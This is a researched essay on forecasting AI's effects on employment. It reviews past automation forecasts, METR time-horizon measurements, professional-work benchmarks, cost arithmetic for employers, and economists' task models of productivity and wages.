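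*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, forecast that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. A group of machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, given enough data and the best equipment of the day. An algorithm then learned which features went with each label, such as how much the job depended on originality, persuasion or nimble fingers, and estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% made up 47% of employment. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two" but did not try to estimate how many would be.

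Many readers still took the figure as a forecast of job losses. Read that way, it has done badly so far, since the number of people with jobs in the US rose from about 144 million in 2013 to 163.6 million in November 2026, though the two decades run until 2033. Judged on Frey and Osborne's own terms, the weak step was *capability*, and the errors went in both directions. They rated waiters above 90% and writers below 5%. Thirteen years later, people still serve the food in nearly every restaurant, while language models write a great deal of text. The labels came from researchers in the relevant field, who could not predict which capability would arrive first.

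Alan Blinder's forecast concerned offshoring rather than AI, but it reasoned in the same way, from what technology permits to what employers do. In *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, estimated that firms could move between 22% and 29% of US jobs abroad, either already or within a decade or two. He judged each occupation by whether the worker had to be in a particular place or face to face with customers. He stated that his figure was an estimate of potential, as Frey and Osborne's was.

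Adam Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, found no exodus of the jobs that Blinder had rated most offshorable. Many had become remote jobs inside the US instead. Blinder was largely right about what was technically possible, as the pandemic showed a year later, when much office work moved to employees' homes. His forecast failed on *diffusion*, because most firms never moved the jobs abroad. Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, which sells access to remote freelancers, so he had an interest in calming fears of remote work, but his comparison used public employment figures that other economists could check.

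### Do the errors sort by profession?

Transformer describes the present dispute as one between people who build AI, who expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, and people who study labour markets, who don't. Economists and AI researchers have made similar mistakes in past forecasts. Blinder, an economist, and Hinton, an AI researcher, both moved too quickly from what technology could do to what employers would do with it. Simon, also an economist, was wrong by decades about what machines would be able to do.

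Economists have also underrated machines. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that it had self-driving cars on public roads, and driverless taxis now make that turn every day. The choice of examples can therefore make technologists seem prone to exaggerate, as with Hinton and Simon, or economists seem unimaginative, as with Levy and Murnane.

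A few famous forecasts cannot show which profession is more accurate, because people remember them largely for having failed. If one profession were wrong 10% of the time and the other 60%, a list of notorious errors would look much the same for both. A fair comparison needs every forecast each profession made on a common set of questions, including the dull ones that came true. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers come closer to that and are better evidence of accuracy.

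The cases show where a forecast is likely to go wrong. In three of the four, either the forecaster or his readers treated an estimate of what could happen as an estimate of what would. Anyone commissioning a forecast can guard against that by asking for a separate number for each step between the two. The cases are much less useful for guessing whether Amodei is wrong about capability. Simon had to imagine the machines of 1985, whereas researchers in 2026 can test existing systems, which already do many things that computers could not do when Simon made his forecast.

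### Company leaders and the economists they pay

On 22 April 2026 Business Insider published an interview with Acemoglu, listed on his research centre's website as MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026). According to Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026), he said technologists often fall prey to "motivated reasoning", believing in their models' abilities because they need to compete and raise money. LeCun makes the same complaint about chief executives.

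Acemoglu also gave a reason unrelated to motives. He said that many white-collar jobs are "messy", and that even coding, translation and customer service, which he considers vulnerable, involve interpretation, empathy and problem-solving that are difficult for AI. Researchers can test that claim by observing how well AI does those jobs when firms assign them to it. Amodei's need for investors doesn't show whether he is right, because he would need them just as much if he were.

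People who sell AI do have a commercial interest in forecasts about jobs, but that interest can favor either alarming or reassuring ones. A warning that AI will replace half of junior office staff may impress investors and large customers, but it may also alarm voters and invite regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI runs, said that he "pretty much disagree[s] with almost everything" Amodei has said about jobs, according to Capacity. Both men profit when companies spend more on AI, yet they make opposite forecasts. We therefore can't reliably predict someone's forecast from the fact that he sells AI, and we should be slow to explain either man's forecast that way.

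Economists increasingly work for AI companies too. OpenAI hired Ronnie Chatterji as chief economist in 2024 and later began academic collaborations with researchers including Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Infobae reports that Acemoglu is worried by the companies' growing interest in funding research on the future of work. A company can influence what the public learns without asking anyone to change a result, by choosing which questions its economists study, which data outsiders may see and which findings come out first.

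But these economists can see records of how people use AI that no university has, and they sometimes publish things that are awkward for their employers. Peter McCrory's July finding that AI had not visibly affected US unemployment is some evidence of independence, though less than it seems, because a company facing public anger about jobs might welcome a reassuring economist. A better example is his September conversation with Furman at Harvard, which 赵 (2026) reported in Chinese in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. McCrory described a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge, as a way to discourage excessive use of AI, and made a comparison awkward for a company that sells AI by likening it to taxes on carbon and tobacco.

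### Safety specialists and professional sceptics

AI safety specialists also have an interest in the outcome of the debate, because their jobs, grants and standing depend on other people taking the risk seriously. Selection probably affects their estimates more than money does, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. A survey of safety specialists would therefore show high estimates of the risk of catastrophe even if no grant had ever swayed anyone's judgement, so the average is hard to interpret.

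Some AI researchers have made sacrifices to say what they think. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. (OpenAI later let departing staff keep theirs.) Sacrifices like these are good evidence that a person is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have also given up a great deal for false beliefs.

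METR's trial is a useful case because its result ran against METR's apparent interest. METR told the developers it recruited that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research and so create a feedback loop. A large speedup would have made that work look more urgent, but METR reported that AI slowed the developers down.

Sceptics can be just as attached to their positions. In 2024 Acemoglu published an estimate that AI would raise US total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, and perhaps by less than 0.53%. If the gains turn out to be ten times as large, his reputation will suffer. But he signed "We Must Act Now", so he still takes larger changes seriously. LeCun has a commercial stake as well as a reputational one. AMI Labs is developing an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and it will find investors more easily if they believe,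 as he does, that those models are a dead end.

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes an article in which Acemoglu grants that current models do things that conflict with human objectives. But he asks whose objectives are meant, and points to the interests of AI leaders, whose wealth and political influence have grown enormously. These points matter a great deal for deciding who should control AI, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

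### How much an interest should count

A speaker's interests affect how much we learn from their claims. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, and a disinterested expert tells you that it will. If she would say so in 80% of the cases where it is true and only 20% of those where it is false, your estimate should rise to 50%. If the speaker instead sells AI and would say so in 90% of the cases where it is true and 75% of those where it is false, your estimate should rise only to 23%, because you would probably have heard the claim either way.

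Your estimate should not fall below 20%, because discounting the seller's claim only takes you back towards what you thought before he spoke, which should rest on other evidence. People often mistakenly treat a seller's enthusiasm as a reason to believe the opposite. If the same seller told you that AI would not be able to do the work, your estimate should drop to about 9%, since he would rarely say so. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure how often Amodei would issue his warning if it were false. But the same arithmetic applies to a safety specialist who says the risk is high, or to a well-known sceptic who says progress is about to stall. Someone who discounts only the forecasters he already disagrees with will keep the view he started with.

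The discount matters most when we have only the speaker's word, and much less when others can check his data. McCrory's work includes both kinds of claim. His July comparison used public federal unemployment figures. But he identified the most exposed occupations from records of how people use Claude, according to International Business Times UK, so outsiders would want to repeat the comparison with a different list. At Harvard he also estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points to labour productivity growth. That estimate depends on Anthropic's own records of users' tasks. Calculating time saved from those records requires judging how long each task would have taken without Claude, and the developers in METR's study misjudged this even for their own work.

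## Take the capability estimate from AI research

The first two rows of the unemployment table above cover what AI systems can do and how much of it they do reliably and cheaply enough. AI researchers know more about both than economists do, but they measure success on sets of tasks, mostly in software, so a forecaster has to convert their results into a share of working hours.

### METR's time horizons

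The most widely quoted measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. A system with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled programmers and other specialists on most of them. One task takes three seconds (which of four files is a shell script?), and another, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and software scored the attempts. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve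 for each system:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%, which is *h* × *e*^(−1.39/β) with natural logarithms.

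Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a system that succeeds at four-hour tasks half the time reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 48 minutes. A system that succeeds at four-hour tasks 80% of the time has a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. If horizons double every four months, the second system is about nine months of progress ahead of the first.

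| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

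METR (2026) published the first four values in January. In March it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%.

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. A system that completes almost every task also fails too rarely for METR to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, reproduces a higher estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but Todd extrapolated it from Anthropic's index of general capability.

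The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time also depends on the starting year. In METR's January figures, it was 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

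*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026. On tasks that software can score, the exponential trend continued. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The models are improving at this work too. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

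### Tests on professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others compared the AI's result with a person's without knowing which was which. At launch the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

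A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and games. The best AI agent at launch completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

The same generation of AI systems scored nearly 50% on GDPval and under 3% on the Remote Labor Index, though both test professional work. GDPval supplies the instructions and files for a single piece of work, while the Remote Labor Index requires a whole project, often with several kinds of file that have to fit together. Both scores date from the tests' launches and don't describe the systems on sale in November 2026, so a forecaster should look up the current results before using either test.

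AI companies' records of their own staff's work are closer to a real job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam calculates the length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. It is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The lengths people infer from general capability scores, for the same success rate, are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing.

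OpenAI's figures partly support him. Fitting METR's curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges of task length gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them. But it suggests that both sides could be right, because agents may be completing many more long tasks while still failing at a persistent minority of short ones. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will care more about the short tasks.

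### What a success rate is worth to an employer

Suppose a task takes an employee *T* hours. The employer instead gives it to an AI system that succeeds with probability *p*, and the employee spends *c* hours checking the result and redoes every failure from scratch. The employee then spends an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours per task, which saves *pT* − *c* hours.

| Staff hours per 100 tasks | Without AI | System that succeeds 50% of the time | System that succeeds 80% of the time |
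|---|---|---|---|
| Task takes 4 hours, check takes 30 minutes | 400 | 250 | 130 |
| Task takes 4 hours, check takes 2 hours | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| Task takes 40 minutes, check takes 30 minutes | 67 | 83 | 63 |

If checking the system's work takes half an hour, raising its success rate from 50% to 80% nearly halves the remaining staff time. If checking takes two hours, as it might for a contract that a lawyer must read in full, the system with a 50% success rate saves no staff time.

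The 40-minute row matters because METR's times come mostly from people who are new to the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A "four-hour" task might take an experienced employee 40 minutes, in which case the 50% system wastes her time. That is one plausible reason the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who knew their code well, worked more slowly with AI.

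The table assumes that the employee catches every failure. If one failure in ten gets past her, the 50% system leaves five bad pieces of work in every hundred and the 80% system leaves two. That may not matter much for first drafts of advertisements, but five wrong tax returns could easily cost more than the time saved is worth.

Retrying failed tasks helps less than one might expect because an agent fails some tasks every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%. The rate would rise to 75% if the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task. But an employer can learn which tasks the agent always gets right and delegate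 those with very little checking, so a 50% system can be more useful than it appears from the table.

The cost of using AI is hard to judge from the price per token, because an agent can use billions of tokens. Meta released a model called Muse Ember for repetitive work in November 2026, at $0.10 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. That would pay for 40 hours of work at $60 an hour. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the spending is worth it, since the median respondent to a survey would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months, but an accounts department could not justify spending that much on matching invoices.

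An employer therefore needs to know the cost per accepted result. Suppose a run costs $10, staff cost $60 an hour, checking takes half an hour, and staff redo failed tasks by hand. A four-hour task then costs an average of $160 with the 50% system and $88 with the 80% system, compared with $240 by hand alone.

### Old capability figures

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of treating an old measurement as a limit on what AI can do. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity is a good example because he stated his inputs clearly.

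| Input | Where it came from | Comparison in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can affect about 20% of the economy's tasks | *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated whether language models could halve the time a task takes | GPT-4, then the newest model, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Mythos Preview's is at least 270 times as long |
| Automation will pay for 23% of those tasks within ten years | A study from January 2024 of what computer vision systems cost to build and run | Firms can rent general-purpose agents without building a system for each task |
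| AI saves 27% of labour costs on a task | The average of two experiments, in writing and customer service, with tools from 2020 to 2023 | Those tools helped a person with each piece of text. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks alone |

None of this was careless in 2024, when hardly any later evidence existed. But anyone who quotes the result in late 2026 is relying on a capability estimate made when GPT-4 was new. It would also be wrong to multiply the effect on jobs by 270, because the growth in horizons comes mostly from software tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues had already allowed for programs that developers might build on top of language models. A forecaster should rate the tasks again using current systems and prices, then rerun the economic model.

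Estimates for physical work also need updating. Eloundou and colleagues rated most physical tasks as unexposed because they were studying language models. In November 2026 PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. One failure in 25 may still be too many for a fast production line, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI has no effect on such work.

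### What insiders know

According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. With internal models included, Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before then. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

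Even well-informed outsiders had underestimated this. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster who looks only at public models may therefore start with a capability estimate that is several months out of date.

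Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not.

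First-hand experience with AI is weaker evidence than it sounds. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. They may be misjudging the effect, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Even if they are right, the company's measured progress only about doubled, so most of the individual gain did not carry over to the company's overall results. There is no obvious reason to expect more of it to carry over at an ordinary firm.

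Insiders also spend their days on the work that AI does best. Programming is digital, and software can often check the result at once, so AI is easier to train and test on it. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and found that agents' scores fall substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Most office jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who repost METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

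Other kinds of work may still follow the same trend from a lower starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If horizons in some office job are ten times shorter than in software and double every four months, that job is only about 13 months behind. Insiders have been right to expect fast progress in software, and outsiders should take their predictions about the next year of it seriously. But insiders have little more evidence than anyone else about whether a hospital administrator's work will follow 13 months later or ten years later.

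### What to ask for

Someone commissioning a jobs forecast should ask AI researchers for these figures before giving the question to economists:

1. **Success rates on the occupation's own tasks**, for current systems and for the date of the forecast. If results exist only for software, the researchers should say so and widen the range.
2. **The longest task the system completes at 50% and at 80%**, and whether the times are a newcomer's or an experienced employee's. METR has too few very short tasks to measure 99%, so an employer who wants to stop checking the work will need a trial of its own.
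3. **The price per accepted result**, including failed runs, checking and redoing, at current prices and at the prices expected on the forecast date.
4. **The name and release date of every system tested.** Insiders who say that an unreleased system does better should give a number that outsiders can check after its release.
5. **A low and a high estimate.** Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. By March 2027 it would be about 52 hours if it doubled every seven months and 128 if it doubled every four. Allowing for ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 widens the range to between 23 and 294 hours, or from three working days to more than seven working weeks. The economists should run their model at both ends.
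6. **A result that would make the forecast obsolete.** Sarma and colleagues suggest revising forecasts that assume slow progress once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the top of that range would reach this point by March 2027.

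## Estimate job effects with economists' task models

Success rates and costs show what an AI system can do for one employer. To estimate the effects on jobs and pay across an economy, economists usually use a *task model*. They treat production as a list of tasks, such as checking an invoice or loading a lorry, and work out which ones people will do and which ones machines will do more cheaply.

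### Why automation can raise or lower employment

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which economists call *displacement*. But the product becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things. Employers then need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Over time people also find work in new tasks, such as running a website, which nobody did in 1985.

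Which of these forces is stronger depends on how many tasks machines take over and how much output rises. Suppose production consists of 100 tasks with equal spending on each, and people do 60 of them, so workers receive 60% of income. If machines take over five of those tasks, workers' share falls to 55%. If the number of workers stays the same, average pay also falls unless output rises by more than 9%.

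| | Tasks done by people, out of 100 | Output | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines slightly cheaper than people | 55 | 102 | 94 |
| Machines much cheaper than people | 55 | 112 | 103 |
| Machines slightly cheaper, but new tasks for people appear | 59 | 103 | 101 |

The output figures are invented, but they show why a mediocre machine may hurt workers more than an excellent one. For example, a self-checkout till that costs almost as much as a cashier removes the cashier's job without making groceries noticeably cheaper.

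Everyone in the table keeps a job, and only pay changes. If minimum wages or contracts hold pay at 100, employers in the second row will cut at least 6% of jobs instead. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that standard models do not determine how rapid technological change affects employment in the short run, and predict no effect in the long run. The long-run prediction means only that people who want work eventually find it at some wage, possibly a much lower one.

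### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a task model to estimate AI's effect on productivity. He relies on Hulten's theorem, which covers small cost savings in one part of an economy. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the saving, so if a tenth of GDP becomes 5% cheaper to produce, TFP rises by 0.5%. Applied to AI, the calculation has four inputs:

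TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth using AI for × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.7% over ten years.

Out of every $100 of GDP, tasks worth $19.90 are exposed to AI, and firms find AI worth using within ten years on $4.58 worth of those tasks. Labour accounts for $2.61 of that $4.58, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 70 cents.

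These are the inputs of the April 2024 draft, which gave 0.71%. A later version lowered the figure to 0.66%. Acemoglu thought even 0.71% was probably too high, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose success is easy to recognise. He expected AI to save less where the right decision depends on context and nobody can measure success objectively, so he also gave a lower figure of 0.55%. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the blogger warns that these gains are for the whole decade. The yearly gain is only 0.07 percentage points, whereas the blogger would have found 0.71 points a year plausible.

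Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got almost exactly that, an estimated gain of 0.68 points a year. Philippe Aghion, like Acemoglu, is on LeCun's list of people to trust about jobs. The last column below shows how the ten-year gain changes when only one of Acemoglu's inputs is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
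|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those worth using AI for | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | |

The inputs multiply, so the gap is a factor of 3.02 × 2.17 × 1.48, or 9.7. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for about half of the gap, the share worth using AI for accounts for a third, and the saving accounts for the remaining sixth.

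Aghion and Bunel have the better argument about what share of the tasks AI could do are worth using it for. Acemoglu's figure of 23% reflects costs in early 2024, and he holds it constant for a decade. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, in line with recent experience, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80%.

The evidence on savings is more evenly balanced. Both papers use an experiment in which AI improved productivity at writing tasks by 40%. Acemoglu averages this with the 14% gain that customer service staff made in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel use the 25% gain that the staff reached a few months later, and add the 56% gain from the programming experiment with the basic web server. Acemoglu left that experiment out because the task was too narrow, and METR's trial on large, established projects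 suggests he was right.

Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is the weakest of the three. It comes from a study that compared AI with workers' abilities rather than their tasks, and the much higher result probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly. They apply the full 40% saving to the whole exposed share, although the experiments measured that saving on tasks that suited AI well. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, the formula gives 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 points a year. All these inputs predate current AI systems, so the middle figure is useful mainly for seeing which input matters.

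Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, by comparing AI with two earlier technologies. Yearly productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe as electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the US as digital technology spread from 1996 to 2007. If AI resembles either one, growth should rise by a similar amount and then fall back once most firms have adopted AI. The forecast has a reference class of only two cases, and both are famous because productivity rose.

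Neither paper covers AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. It argues that even a modest shift towards AI in research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel accept that their estimate could be too low if AI improves research, and add that it could be too high if suppliers of data and computing power lack competition.

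Multiplying the formula's first three inputs gives the share of working hours that AI would free, which is 1.2% with Acemoglu's figures and 12% with Aghion and Bunel's. Applied to the 163.6 million people employed in the US in November 2026, this means that over ten years AI would free the work of 2 million or 19.6 million people. Amodei's forecast needs at least 10.2 million more unemployed by May 2030, so even Aghion and Bunel's inputs would fall short unless the change came faster or caused a slump. Neither the formula nor the freed hours predict how many people would lose their jobs. Output rises by the full amount only if the people whose work AI takes over find something else useful to do, so the full gain in output is inconsistent with 19.6 million lost jobs.

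### How researchers score exposure

Acemoglu's exposure figure goes back to Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations down into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They gave each task or activity one of three labels:

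- **E0** if a language model would not save that much time
- **E1** if a language model could do so by itself
- **E2** if it could do so only with additional software that developers might build on top of it.

Eloundou and colleagues used the labels to score occupations in three ways. For an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, the lowest score counts only E1 tasks and is 20%. The main score also counts E2 tasks at half weight and is 40%. The highest score counts E1 and E2 tasks in full and is 60%.

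This choice greatly affects the estimate. Based on human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to language models alone. The figure was about 19% with the main score, and up to 49% when additional software and other kinds of generative AI were counted in full. Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the share of workers "highly exposed to AI".

The raters were also a narrow group. Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, rated the physical activities. Most of the remaining human ratings came from contractors who had reviewed language models' answers for the company and mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4, which rated the tasks separately, agreed with the people 81% of the time about whether a task was E1, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because both gave that label to only about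 15% of tasks. Agreement was much better with E2 tasks included. Some scores are still odd, such as the fairly high exposure for barbers.

An exposure score is not a forecast of job loss. Eloundou and colleagues did not separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks that it would help people do, or predict when firms would adopt it. A teacher who uses AI to prepare lessons twice as fast could have the same score as a copywriter who loses clients to it. If every task in an occupation only just met the threshold, the occupation's exposure would be 100%, but the work would still take half as many hours as before.

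The scores also treat a job as a list of separate items. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* discusses their book, *Messy Jobs*. Eloundou and colleagues concede that most of their analysis fails if lists of tasks don't describe jobs properly. Exposure scores are therefore useful for choosing which occupations to study first, but an employer or government needs further evidence before planning for redundancies.

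### When AI can do nearly every task

Acemoglu's formula works for small changes because it holds most of the economy fixed. If AI could do nearly every task, displaced workers would have few tasks to move to, and those few tasks would almost entirely determine the outcome.

Suppose making a product requires ten tasks of one hour each. If machines do nine of them for free, a worker who used to make one product in ten hours can make ten. The worker can't make more without getting faster at the remaining task, the *bottleneck*. Workers have bargaining power because nothing gets made without them. If machines can also do the tenth task, workers lose that power and no longer limit output.

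In reality machines are neither free nor unlimited. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyse what follows from that. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. In the simplest version of their model, machines and people are equally good at the tasks that machines can do, and only people can do the rest. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of work all machines can do and *L* the amount all people can do. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output *Y* and pay *w* are

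*Y* = 1 / (*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²/*L*)

*w* = (*Y*(1 − *a*)/*L*)²

until *a* reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). Beyond that point, there are too few human-only tasks to keep everyone busy, so people also do tasks that machines can do and earn what a machine earns.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Pay when machines can do 3 times as much work as people | Pay when machines can do 7 times as much |
|---|---|---|
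| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the smaller stock of machines, pay more than doubles and then falls back to its starting level, even though output quadruples. The fall is complete by the time machines can do 75% of tasks. A larger stock delays the fall, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Workers can't win that race once machines can do everything, because more machines no longer make human work scarce. A forecaster who sees pay rising as AI spreads therefore can't conclude that it will keep rising.

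Korinek and Suh's results depend mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks for people to turn to, and in one such simulation they rise about as fast as they did over the past century. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it. In simulations where that takes five or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast but wages collapse. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large batch of office work but leaves many harder tasks. Wages also collapse, then recover as firms build enough machines to make workers scarce again.

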